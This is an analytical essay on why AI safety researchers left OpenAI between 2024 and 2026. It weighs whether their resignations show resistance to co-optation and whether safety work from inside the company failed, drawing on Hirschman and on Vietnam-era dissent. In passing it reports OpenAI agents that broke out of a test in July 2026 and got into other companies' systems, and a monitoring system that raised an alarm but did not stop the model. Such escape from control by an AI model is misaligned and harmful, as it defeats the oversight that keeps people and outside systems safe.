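David Robinson resigned at about the same time and explained why on 3 October in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, through all the departures of 2024. He had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling catastrophic risks, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

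OpenAI releases a system, watches for problems and then improves the safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argued that this worked for ChatGPT but guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more powerful. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

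*OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of Robinson's essay by 华尔街见闻, reports that OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in and that they soon failed again. The monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and someone stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later. Robinson also wrote that, to his knowledge, he had never met a colleague who had worked on keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He concluded that the pressure for safety would have to come from outside the company.

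OpenAI answered that it does "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had done both within the previous three months. But it had paused training after the agents broke into other companies, which is the trial and error Robinson was complaining about. The shelved model is a better counterexample, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before any customer used the model.

Leike had complained in 2024 about priorities and resources. Robinson praised his colleagues' effort and intentions but thought they lacked the time and expertise to do the job, so more computing power for alignment research would not have satisfied him.

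He was not the only one still worried. Staff at several leading AI companies had warned of catastrophic risks in the weeks before his essay, Constantin noted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the industry to slow down, and Altman had backed the plan.

### Speaking together and leaving separately

In June 2024, four current OpenAI employees anonymously signed the open letter on the right to warn. By October 2026, 394 had signed "Pacing the Frontier". Across all companies, more than three-quarters of those who signed it on the first day gave their names.

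The 2024 letter asked AI companies to accept limits on their own behaviour, including a promise not to punish staff who published confidential information as a last resort. The 2026 statement instead asked a government to prepare for a slowdown that might never happen. It did not ask OpenAI to stop or delay anything, and nobody threatened to resign if it failed. In November 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's staff had made a specific demand, threatened to leave, and got what they wanted within days.

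People who leave can make demands that are hard to make from inside. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign the exit agreement, and the press coverage that followed, forced OpenAI to drop a policy that embarrassed it. Staff probably could not have achieved that with a petition, even one signed by their own chief scientist. But people who leave have little influence over decisions they don't know about. Nobody outside OpenAI could have run the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra or explained the results to the board.

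By 2026, the distinction between leavers and stayers had also become less clear. Schulman, Leike, Todor Markov and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who all left OpenAI in 2024, were working for rival companies when they signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day. Kokotajlo could not have joined them, because the statement was for people who work at AI companies. Jacob Coxon signed as an Anthropic researcher in July but resigned in September to draw attention to what he considered reckless development.

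### If they had stayed

Nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if the safety staff who left in 2024 had stayed. Leike might have won the argument about security and monitoring before the summer of 2026, and the agents might then never have escaped. Or he might have spent two more years asking for computing power without getting it.

The departures also changed OpenAI. It announced its Safety and Security Committee ten days after Leike's public criticism. OpenAI might have created one anyway, but the criticism made it harder to do nothing, and the committee on which Christiano now sits may exist partly because people resigned. Some of the newcomers might not have joined if the people who left had still held the senior posts. Resigning also allowed Leike to do safety research at Anthropic.

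Comparing 2024 with 2026 does not solve the problem, because too much else changed. The models became far more capable, and OpenAI had to explain a break-in. Altman linked the first pause in training to the break-in. If the shock of the July break-in made managers take a bad test result seriously in September, the same safety staff might have lost the argument with the same evidence a year earlier.

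## Does leaving show that these people resisted co-optation?

Some people in the field took Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement as proof of his character. A forum post, *AI and Integrity*, proposed a yearly prize of perhaps $100,000 for someone who had borne a personal cost to keep their integrity while working on AI, with Kokotajlo as a possible first winner. It is tempting to extend the same reasoning to everyone who left in 2024:

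1. People whom a company has co-opted do not give up position and money over principle.
2. The leavers gave up position and money over principle.
3. So OpenAI had not co-opted them.

The argument is valid, but its first premise holds only for some meanings of "co-optation", and its second holds for only a few of the 21 people who left. It is strong for those few, especially Kokotajlo, but weak for the group as a whole.

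### What the leavers gave up

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, so they did not give up their positions. Of the 19 who left by choice, five blamed the company's conduct. Brundage, Campbell and Adler cited independence, the end of a team's work, and fear of the pace of AI. A generous reader could call those reasons principled too, which would bring the total to eight of the 21 people.

How much money they gave up is harder to assess. Everyone who resigned lost future pay from OpenAI, but those who signed the exit agreement kept the equity they had already earned, and some soon had well-paid work elsewhere. Kokotajlo is the only one of the 21 known to have put most of his family's savings at risk.

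The resignations also lacked a clear trigger. Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* (2026) gives Elliot Richardson as the standard example of a resignation on principle. Richardson, Richard Nixon's attorney general, resigned rather than carry out Nixon's order to fire the special prosecutor Archibald Cox. Anyone could see what obeying that one order would mean. Leike instead described a long disagreement that reached a breaking point, and Kokotajlo has said that he gradually lost trust in OpenAI's leaders. Neither pointed to a limit he had set in advance. They may have been just as sincere as Richardson, since a company can become reckless without giving an outrageous order. But outsiders can't name a date by which a principled person should have left.

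### What a resignation can rule out

Someone who resigns over safety probably doesn't share the employer's view of safety when they leave, but it is less certain that they rejected it in earlier years. Marginal Revolution argues that staying corrupts people because those who would refuse one big betrayal give in to "a steady drip of small compromises". A researcher could make such compromises for two years before noticing and resigning.

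Beliefs can also drift on one question but not another. A researcher might lose all confidence in OpenAI's managers and resign to join a competitor, while still believing that some company with better managers ought to win the race to AGI.

If co-optation means buying someone's silence, the test is whether they speak after they leave. The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017) describes how Anthony Lake and three other aides quit the staff of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, without publicising their reasons. State Department officials who resigned over Bosnia in the early 1990s did make their reasons public. One of them, George Kenney, said that reading Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* as a graduate student had shaped his views.

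People who leave quietly can also speak out later. James Mattis did not criticise Trump in public when he resigned in late 2018, but he did in June 2020, as Adelman describes. William Saunders criticised OpenAI in public only a few months after he left. Anyone who classified either man by his first weeks of silence would have been wrong.

A resignation is almost no evidence of what the company had gained from the person's name and work. A sincere researcher is more useful to the company, because recruits and legislators are more likely to trust it if it employs someone who obviously means what they say.

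If co-optation means granting a group's demands only on paper, a resignation can be evidence that it happened. Leike said that his team had struggled to get the computing power OpenAI had promised. The more we believe him, the stronger the case that OpenAI had accepted the safety researchers' programme in words without providing the resources for it. His resignation is therefore evidence both that he was independent and that OpenAI had co-opted his team's programme.

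### The tame dissenters of the Vietnam War

Hirschman described a case in which an organisation welcomed dissent and carried on as before. He took it from *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968), an essay by an East Asia specialist who had worked at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. Thomson wanted to explain why so many able people had taken the United States deeper into the war. Part of his answer was that some people in the government had doubts, and their colleagues made them comfortable.

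Thomson called this "the domestication of dissenters". The dissenter wanted to stay in the group, and the others wanted a clear conscience. When George Ball, the under secretary of state, began to voice doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become the official devil's advocate and asked him from time to time to make his case. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, and the others could feel that they had given his side a full hearing, while the escalation continued. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he had felt dignified and accepted when his boss called him his "favorite dove".

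Thomson also described an "effectiveness" trap. An official's most valuable asset is a reputation for being effective, and pressing an unpopular argument too often damages it. So officials give way on today's issue to keep their influence over later ones, and they don't resign because that would end it.

The administration also used its doubters to calm the public. One of Thomson's senior colleagues, also a doubter, spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations about Vietnam, because people like him were thought best able to soothe intellectuals who opposed the war. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet, *Why Vietnam*. He argued for adding a question mark to the title but lost.

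By Thomson's account, the Johnson administration used Ball's dissent to make its own decisions feel more respectable, which did not require him to change his mind or keep quiet. Ball still resigned in the autumn of 1966, so a resignation does not prove that the person was never co-opted.

Ball's defenders have a good reply, because dissent that changes no decision at the time can still persuade people who will matter later. The American Conservative reports that Moyers, Dean Acheson (a former secretary of state) and Clark Clifford (who became defence secretary in 1968) all credited Ball's memos with turning them against the war. Thomson also allowed that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. But the columnist Walter Lippmann, a friend of Ball's, considered his decision to stay an unforgivable mistake, and *Going to War in Vietnam* (2007) presents his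 dissent as phased and sometimes inconsistent.

Some of what happened at OpenAI resembles Ball's position. Brundage's job was to advise on readiness for AGI. The executives and the board heard his criticisms, but he still thought the company was not ready when he left.

The Superalignment team fits less well with the idea of co-optation, in which managers give tame dissenters a friendly hearing and then ignore them. OpenAI's managers repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power, and Sutskever, who co-led the team, voted to dismiss the chief executive.

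Leaving was also easier for OpenAI's researchers than for Thomson's colleagues. Thomson thought American officials were especially reluctant to resign in protest because they had no seat in parliament to return to. In 2024, a well-known AI safety researcher could join a rival company or a nonprofit, or find investors to fund a new laboratory. Resigning from OpenAI therefore took less courage than resigning from the White House and is weaker evidence of independence.

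### Which exits reveal the most

An exit is strong evidence of independence if a co-opted person would be unlikely to leave in the same way. The Strategy Bridge's *Exit as Voice* (2020), an essay about generals and admirals, treats resignation as a way of speaking that is believable because it involves personal sacrifice. The table ranks the 2024 exits by this test, most revealing first.

| Kind of exit | Examples | Would a co-opted person do the same? |
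|---|---|---|
| Refusing money in order to speak | Kokotajlo | Hardly ever, because the money is the reward for silence |
| Criticising the company openly | Leike, Krueger, Saunders | Seldom, though a personal grievance can also produce criticism |
| Leaving quietly | Most of the seven researchers gone by late August | Easily, for any ordinary reason |
| Moving to a well-paid rival post | Schulman | Easily, and with a reward for doing so |
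| Being dismissed | Aschenbrenner, Izmailov | The company makes the choice |

Refusing the money, at the top of the table, is much stronger evidence of independence than leaving quietly, in the middle. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we start by thinking a person is equally likely to be independent or co-opted. If 10% of independent people and 0.5% of co-opted people would refuse the money, a refusal would raise the chance that the person is independent from 50% to 95%. If 40% of independent people and 30% of co-opted people would leave quietly, a quiet exit would raise it only to 57%.

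Leike belongs in two rows, because he criticised OpenAI and then joined Anthropic. His criticism should count for more than the move, because he made it before OpenAI had released anyone from the exit agreements, a risk he could have avoided by leaving quietly. Schulman praised OpenAI's support of alignment research when he moved. He may have been as independent as Leike, but his exit gives us little reason to think so.

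A dismissal is mainly evidence about the employer. If Aschenbrenner is right that his security memo was a major reason OpenAI fired him, then he was willing to annoy his managers on principle. But the evidence for that would be the memo, and he could have written it without being fired.

Kokotajlo's refusal would mean less if he had expected someone to make up the loss. A $100,000 prize would have covered little of it, since TIME put his equity at about $2 million. *AI and Integrity* also advises the judges of its proposed prize not to be too trusting and to have someone investigate the candidates. This is sensible because one costly decision is only moderately good evidence of how a person will behave next time.

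### Leaving late

One objection is that people who resign after a company has got the work it needed from them have not resisted much. By the time these people resigned, OpenAI already had years of their work. Leike had been there about three years, and his team had launched InstructGPT, a language model trained with people's ratings of its answers. Sutskever had been there almost a decade.

Thomson's effectiveness trap explains how someone could stay too long without selling out. The Strategy Bridge adds two opposite excuses officers give for not resigning: that the organisation can't do without them, and that one person's protest would change nothing. Both justify staying, so an officer can easily move from one to the other.

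How much the delay counts against the researchers depends on when they should have known better. OpenAI promised the computing power in July 2023, and it would have been unreasonable to resign before finding out whether the company would deliver. The board crisis came that November. Kokotajlo told Goldman that after the safety-focused directors had gone, "There was no turning back". Saunders resigned three months after the crisis, Kokotajlo after five and Leike after six. Those are short delays for people deciding whether to give up the job they thought mattered most. Kokotajlo regrets waiting even that long, but a delay of a few months doesn't show that someone was co-opted.

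This is a reason to think well of the three who left, but it doesn't reduce what OpenAI gained from them. The company would have kept the same methods and papers if they had all resigned on the day Altman returned.

### Losing an internal fight

Executives who lose a struggle over power or a budget often resign, whatever it was about. Sutskever tried and failed to remove Altman, and Leike lost an argument with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. Perhaps they left because they had lost, and their principles had little to do with it.

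This objection largely succeeds for Sutskever. His resignation in May 2024 adds little evidence of independence, because he had already lost most of his influence and gave no principled reason for leaving. The best evidence is that he risked his position in November 2023, although three days after Altman was dismissed, he signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return.

A quarrel over territory is a less convincing explanation for Leike. He complained about his own team's budget, as a manager who only wanted a larger one would have, but he also asked for more work on security, confidentiality and effects on society, much of which other people would have led. This is only modest evidence, because he had already resigned and had little to lose by asking on behalf of others, but it fits a disagreement about safety better than one about territory.

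Kokotajlo, Saunders and Krueger did not run large parts of OpenAI and had no obvious role in a contest for control of it. A power struggle among its leaders doesn't explain why Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, would risk most of his savings.

Losing an argument with a manager is also some evidence of independence, because a thoroughly co-opted person would not have been willing to argue. That evidence comes mostly from the argument, so we would have had it even if the person had stayed.

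### What about the people who stayed?

Even if every leaver was independent, it would not follow that OpenAI had co-opted the people who remained. By Kokotajlo's count, 14 of about 30 left and 16 stayed. Suppose each of the 30 was either independent or co-opted, and that independent people were more likely to leave. If *n* is the number of independent people, *i* the chance that an independent person leaves and *c* the chance that a co-opted person leaves, the expected number of exits is

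*i* × *n* + *c* × (30 − *n*) = 14

With *i* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.1, this becomes 0.5*n* + 3 = 14, so *n* is 22. About 13 of them would have left and about 9 stayed. Raising *i* to 0.9 lowers *n* to about 14, of whom only one or two would have stayed. The table also includes a third case, in which co-opted people are more likely to leave, perhaps because they are quicker to accept a better offer.

| Chance an independent person leaves | Chance a co-opted person leaves | Independent among the 30 | Independent among the 14 leavers | Independent among the 16 stayers |
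|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 22 | about 13 | about 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | about 14 | about 12 | 1 or 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | about 13 | 4 | about 9 |

Kokotajlo's count is consistent with all three cases. The stayers could be mostly independent or almost entirely co-opted, and in the third case most of the leavers are co-opted too. That case is implausible for the leavers who spoke, given what they said and gave up, but the number of exits doesn't rule it out.

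Departures can also make it look as though the people who remain have changed their minds. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* starts with the observation that cults often become more fervent after a prophecy fails. Members may talk themselves into believing harder, or the doubters may leave, which raises the average belief of those who remain. In the first row of the table, the independent share of the safety staff falls from 73% to 55% without anyone changing their opinion. So if OpenAI's safety staff sounded closer to management in 2025 than in 2023, that alone would not show that the company had won anyone over.

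People can also stay on principle. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo 2020) presents a mathematical model of government officials whose president imposes a policy they dislike. An official can help carry out the policy or resign. Resigning gives officials "clean hands", but it doesn't stop the policy and it ends their influence over later policy. In the model, a range of moderates are the most likely to quit. Some of the president's most extreme opponents stay because they hope to make better policy under a friendlier successor. After several changes of president, the officials who remain are mainly highly motivated extremists and moderates who make little effort.

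OpenAI differs from the model in a way that should have pushed committed people to leave. Altman did not face an election, and the board had just tried and failed to remove him, so waiting for a friendlier chief executive was unlikely to work, especially for anyone who expected AGI within a few years. But Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could work on projects similar to Superalignment's, so they had a reason to stay that did not require giving up their goals.

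People's later actions help somewhat in choosing between the table's rows. Leo Gao, who had been slow to sign the staff letter in 2023, was still at OpenAI in 2026. Brundage, Ngo and Adler all resigned in the months after Kokotajlo's count, and their explanations suggest independent judgement. Kokotajlo may not have included all four among his 16, but if he did, at least four independent people were still at OpenAI in August 2024, compared with the one or two in the second row. That would favour a lower chance of leaving, closer to 0.6 than to 0.9. Either way, judging people by whether they had stayed would have meant calling Ngo co-opted in October and independent in mid-November, though his opinion of OpenAI had probably hardly changed.

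## Does it show that working on safety from inside failed?

The argument that working from inside failed has two premises: safety researchers joined OpenAI to change its conduct, and the people best placed to change it concluded that they could not. Salib made a similar argument a week after Leike resigned. Leike's account of his long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders supports the second premise well.

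The first premise is weaker, because people joined for different reasons, and whether working from inside failed depends on what they meant to achieve. Leike said he joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place to do alignment research, and a researcher can do good work at a company whose decisions she dislikes. Others wanted to learn how an AI company operates, or to be close enough to raise the alarm.

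### Failed at what?

The evidence from 2024 best supports the claim that people inside OpenAI could not steer the company. Leike could not change its priorities, and when four directors tried to remove its chief executive, he was back within days and three of them lost their seats. But these people could have fallen short of the change they thought necessary and still had some effect. Kokotajlo lost confidence in OpenAI but still thought he had probably made a positive difference there. Both judgments can be right if the company would have been more careless without him.

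The research, by contrast, partly succeeded. The Superalignment team published its weak-to-strong experiments within six months, using models that outsiders did not have. Any other company can use published work, even if OpenAI ignores it. The research would probably have gone further with the promised computing power, which the team lacked for some experiments. Some papers also went unwritten because nobody was allowed to write them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* dates the tighter limits on publishing to around 2022, when OpenAI and DeepMind began to commercialise their products, so at least one of the obstacles was not unique to OpenAI.

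Failure at one company is only weak evidence that the strategy fails at every company. Suppose, using invented figures, that we think two views are equally likely. The hopeful view is that inside work succeeds at 40% of AI companies, and the gloomy view is that it succeeds at 5%. One failure would lower the probability of the hopeful view from 50% to 39%, and a second, at an unrelated company, would lower it to 29%. Anthropic's founders left over safety in 2021, but they too left OpenAI, so their departure is not evidence from a second company.

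Anyone who thinks working on safety from inside fails at every lab needs reasons that apply to every lab. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* offers some. It argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn more general systems into products, and that research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. The strength of these reasons doesn't depend on whether anyone resigned from OpenAI.

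### What OpenAI gained from its safety staff

Well before 2024, some people had concluded that working on safety from inside was doing harm. Oliver Habryka ran an office in Berkeley, California, for people working on catastrophic risks, and decided to close it in early 2023. In messages reproduced in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, he wrote that the AI safety community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he would feel better about a world with none of them. He also guessed that research on training models with people's ratings had removed an obstacle to selling the models, and so drawn far more money into AI. He said he was quite uncertain how much difference the community had made.

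If Habryka was right, working on safety from inside was already failing when OpenAI's safety teams were fully staffed and content. The resignations would then be an improvement, because they deprived OpenAI of skilled people and some of its credibility.

His argument depends on how much safety researchers speed up AI. An anonymous adviser quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) thought the effect was tiny. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add 1/6,000 to the field. That estimate is too low for this group because it treats all researchers as average, while Sutskever co-created GPT-2 and Leike co-invented the training technique that made chatbots useful.

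80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the job anyway. Companies offer a job to the person they expect to do it best, and the high salaries suggest that talent is scarce. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much alignment research reduces the danger on balance, even when it speeds up the field. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to settle the question. The more modest charge, that OpenAI gained talent and credibility from people who feared what it was building, is much harder to dispute.

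### The dispute over OpenAI's job adverts

80,000 Hours also runs a job board, through which people have found jobs at AI companies. In February 2024 Benjamin Hilton, who wrote its advice on the subject, defended listing these jobs. He said working at a leading lab could be the best career step for some readers, even in a role unrelated to safety.

That summer, after the resignations and the dispute over exit agreements, critics asked 80,000 Hours to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI. They accepted that a few people with a clear plan might still do good there, but thought a public job board was a poor way to find them. They believed OpenAI no longer deserved the benefit of the doubt and should have to prove that it was worth joining.

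Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, replied that he had also lost confidence that OpenAI would put preventing a catastrophe first. He had already cut its listings to information security and direct safety work. He kept the security jobs because a reckless company's models become more dangerous if someone steals them. He thought the safety jobs were worth filling even if the people in them had little political power and the company gave priority to the teams making models more capable.

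Barnes's critics answered that OpenAI could call almost any job "alignment", and asked what would change his mind. He said he would be less willing to list a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research for about a year, or rewrote its stated goal to focus less on safety. The first is a reasonable test of whether a team does research, but neither would show whether managers ignored the advice of a team that published good papers.

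80,000 Hours then revised its guide to these jobs. An older version, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance, security and standards as an advantage. In the August 2024 version, 80,000 Hours dropped this advantage and said that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to work there. Koehler (2024), who posted the new version, wrote that events since the original June 2023 guide had made the organisation more concerned about such jobs.

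The revised 80,000 Hours guide still recommends some safety, governance and security jobs at AI companies, because insiders have better access to models, computing power and collaborators. It advises readers to avoid most other jobs there unless they strongly trust the leaders, and to keep friends outside the company and enough money to quit. 80,000 Hours had largely stopped treating the chance to influence a company's direction as a reason to join, but it still considered research a good reason. The evidence from 2024 supports roughly that conclusion.

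### Was it the leaders?

Another view is that the strategy failed at OpenAI because of the people in charge. Kokotajlo said he had lost trust in them. Another former employee wrote that untrustworthy leadership had been a significant factor in their decision to leave, but that bad safety policies had not. The comment appeared under *Ten people on the inside*, a January 2025 essay by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. The former employee added that nobody really knew yet which policies were right, and that many of the policies safety people had pushed for were useful mainly as signals.

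If OpenAI's leaders were the problem, working on safety from inside an AI company might still succeed under better ones. Leike evidently thought it was worth trying, since he went to Anthropic to do what Fortune (2024) called "basically the same job".

Joe Carlsmith made a similar bet in November 2025, when he left the funder Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic decide how its Claude models should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the company probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would like to be. He added that this did not settle whether he should work there, because a particular job can do good even at a company that does harm. He knew people working on safety at companies he thought were worse than Anthropic, and believed they were right to be there.

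Carlsmith also prepared for some of the problems that people had reported at OpenAI. Brundage had left partly because of limits on publishing, and Carlsmith agreed publishing terms with Anthropic before he started. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He planned to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably, and said that losing the ability to write as he wished would be a strong reason to go.

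Such precautions help people leave a company that turns out badly more than they help them choose a good one. Some of OpenAI's staff had chosen the company over other employers because a nonprofit board oversaw it, which seemed sensible at the time. Habryka wrote in 2023 that he could barely distinguish the moral character of Anthropic's leaders from that of the leaders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had recently collapsed. He was admitting how little he could tell from outside, and most applicants know less than he did. A strategy that works only under trustworthy leaders is riskier than it sounds if people have to join before they find out whether the leaders can be trusted.

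### Ten people in a careless company

Shlegeris made a much less ambitious case for staying. In *Ten people on the inside*, he imagined an AI company that professes concern about the danger, but where only ten employees take seriously the risk that its own models might turn against it. They cannot change the company's course, so they look for safety measures that need so few resources and cause so little disruption that the company finds it easier to let them work than to fire them. He wrote that having ten such employees is "much better than zero."

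He sometimes imagined the ten having 3% of the company's computing power. Commenters found this optimistic. Ten people would be 1% of a company with 1,000 researchers, and one commenter thought they would more likely get 0.3% of the computing power because managers would value their work less than other projects. The same commenter doubted that any useful measure could avoid disrupting everyone else's work. Another feared that the company would learn to stop hiring people who worried about such risks. OpenAI's record supports the doubts about computing power, since its managers refused requests from a larger team even though the company had made that team a public promise.

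The departures do not refute Shlegeris, though, because he assumed a careless company from the start. If he is right, each remaining safety researcher matters more after the others have gone. One participant in the discussion had talked to many people who left AI companies over a lack of caution, and said most had found the work very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. This person usually advised against leaving a company with very few safety staff. A researcher can have excellent reasons to resign even if she was still doing some good there.

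### Leaving as part of the plan

The inside strategy always allowed for leaving and speaking out. 80,000 Hours says employees who see something really harmful could complain, blow the whistle or resign, but warns that in many cases this would make no difference or could backfire. By 2026, 80,000 Hours was more enthusiastic. Its *What should you do next?* tells staff at AI companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Its examples include Kokotajlo and Jade Leung, a former head of governance at OpenAI who became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. It also credits current employees with getting clarifications and commitments from OpenAI after they raised concerns about the company's political activities.

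These are real examples of influence, but they can be counted too generously. If staying counts as patience and leaving as completing the plan, no outcome could count as failure.

A fairer test is whether a person achieved something after leaving that they could not have achieved without working at the company. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign the exit agreement passes easily, because only a departing employee could refuse it. His forecasting is a weaker case, since he had written a good forecast before he joined. Leung's experience at OpenAI was surely useful to a government body that deals with AI companies, but she might have reached a similar post without it. There is no public sign that those who left and said nothing used what they had learned.

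### A company outgrowing a faction

All these positions assume that AGI is dangerous. Critics who think the danger is overstated can see the departures as the end of a project that a successful company no longer needed. Colin Fraser argued in May 2024 that OpenAI did spend money on preventing abuse and harmful output, but could not afford basic research into "ill-defined science fiction scenarios". He thought the company's real aim three years earlier would have been to build AGI, but that since ChatGPT's success it had been to sell access to ChatGPT.

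A former OpenAI engineer's essay, *Reflections on OpenAI*, partly supports this account. The engineer found that safety was "more of a thing" at the company than its critics suggest and that many people worked on it, but saw more focus on practical risks than on the ones that worried the Superalignment team.

Salib considered a version of this reading, in which OpenAI was rationally closing an obsolete division while its heads tried to stay relevant. He rejected it because Sutskever and Leike could have moved to equally well-paid work on making OpenAI's models more capable. He also considered whether people inside the company had come to disagree about the danger. Even then, he thought disbanding the team was wildly irresponsible, because only ten months earlier the company had treated its own work as a possible threat to human existence. He concluded that either OpenAI had turned sharply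 away from safety or everyone who had left over safety concerns was deluded.

That choice is too stark, because managers could still have feared AGI while thinking that a separate team was the wrong way to prepare for it, or that the work could wait. But Salib is right that the sceptics have something to explain, because OpenAI had publicly used the danger to justify itself. Even Timothy Lee, a writer who was not worried about existential risk, wanted to know whether Altman had changed his mind about the danger or only about the team.

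If the sceptics were right, the safety researchers failed at unnecessary work, and little was lost. That was easier to believe in 2024 than after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and got into other companies' systems.

### Who is left to complain

Hirschman's work on the Nigerian railways gives a reason to expect that departures would make things worse for anyone still trying to change OpenAI from inside. He wondered why the railways performed so badly in competition with trucks. According to The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, the customers most likely to complain were businesses with cargo to ship, and they quickly switched to trucks. The railways lost their best critics, but this put little pressure on managers, who did not much mind the lost revenue because the government owned and subsidised the railways.

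Parents who care most about education can have the same effect on a state school by moving their children to private ones. Hirschman (1994) described voice in such cases as "fatally weakened".

This happens only if the most demanding people leave first and managers can easily bear the loss. The first was largely true at OpenAI, where both heads of Superalignment resigned within three months of Saunders. The second is less clear. Superalignment sold nothing, so closing it lost the company no customers, but its researchers were harder to replace than a railway's freight. Fortune reported that experienced AI researchers had received pay packages as high as $10 million, and argued that a company's commitment to safety might increasingly affect where they chose to work.

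The opposite view is that resignations make it riskier for managers to ignore the people who stay. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* notes that leaving can improve a group by signalling dissatisfaction. Once several colleagues have gone, managers know that the next complaint may also end in a resignation.

A rough calculation illustrates how the two effects compete. The expected cost of ignoring a group's complaint is

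number of people × chance that each leaves × loss to the company from each departure

Suppose that 30 people each have a 10% chance of leaving if managers ignore them, and that each departure would do the company 1 unit of harm. The expected harm from ignoring them is then 3 units. If 14 leave and the other 16 now each have a 30% chance of following, the expected harm rises to 4.8 units. But if the first to leave were the hardest to replace, and losing one of the others would do only half a unit of harm, it falls to 2.4. Whether the departures help or hurt the remaining staff therefore depends on how much the company still wants to keep them.

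Rival employers complicate this further. Hirschman, prompted by the political theorist Michael Walzer, observed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* that organisations can resist internal democracy more easily when leaving is easy, because they can tell anyone who dislikes a decision to go elsewhere. Because OpenAI's safety researchers could move to Anthropic, they could credibly threaten to leave, but managers could also tell them to go there if they disagreed.

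OpenAI's conduct in the following months fits both views. In September 2024 it made its safety committee independent of management, as one might expect if the departures had worried its leaders. The next month it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which suggests that they were not very concerned about losing more people. Nobody outside the company can say which effect was larger.

### Refusing the bribe and losing the vote

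Kokotajlo's willingness to give up his equity is evidence about him, but OpenAI's conduct depended mostly on its managers, its investors and hundreds of colleagues. He could have resisted co-optation completely even if the plan he joined to carry out failed.

Conversely, a researcher might gradually adopt her employer's outlook, stop raising objections, and invent a method that makes every later model safer. The company would have co-opted her, but her work from inside would still have succeeded as research.

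The two claims are compatible, and some of the same evidence supports both. Leike's description of losing a long argument about priorities is some reason to think both that he had kept his own views and that he could not steer the company.

The two explanations are harder to separate if OpenAI accepted the researchers' programme only on paper, because then working from inside failed through co-optation. The researchers' own independence could not have prevented that kind of failure.
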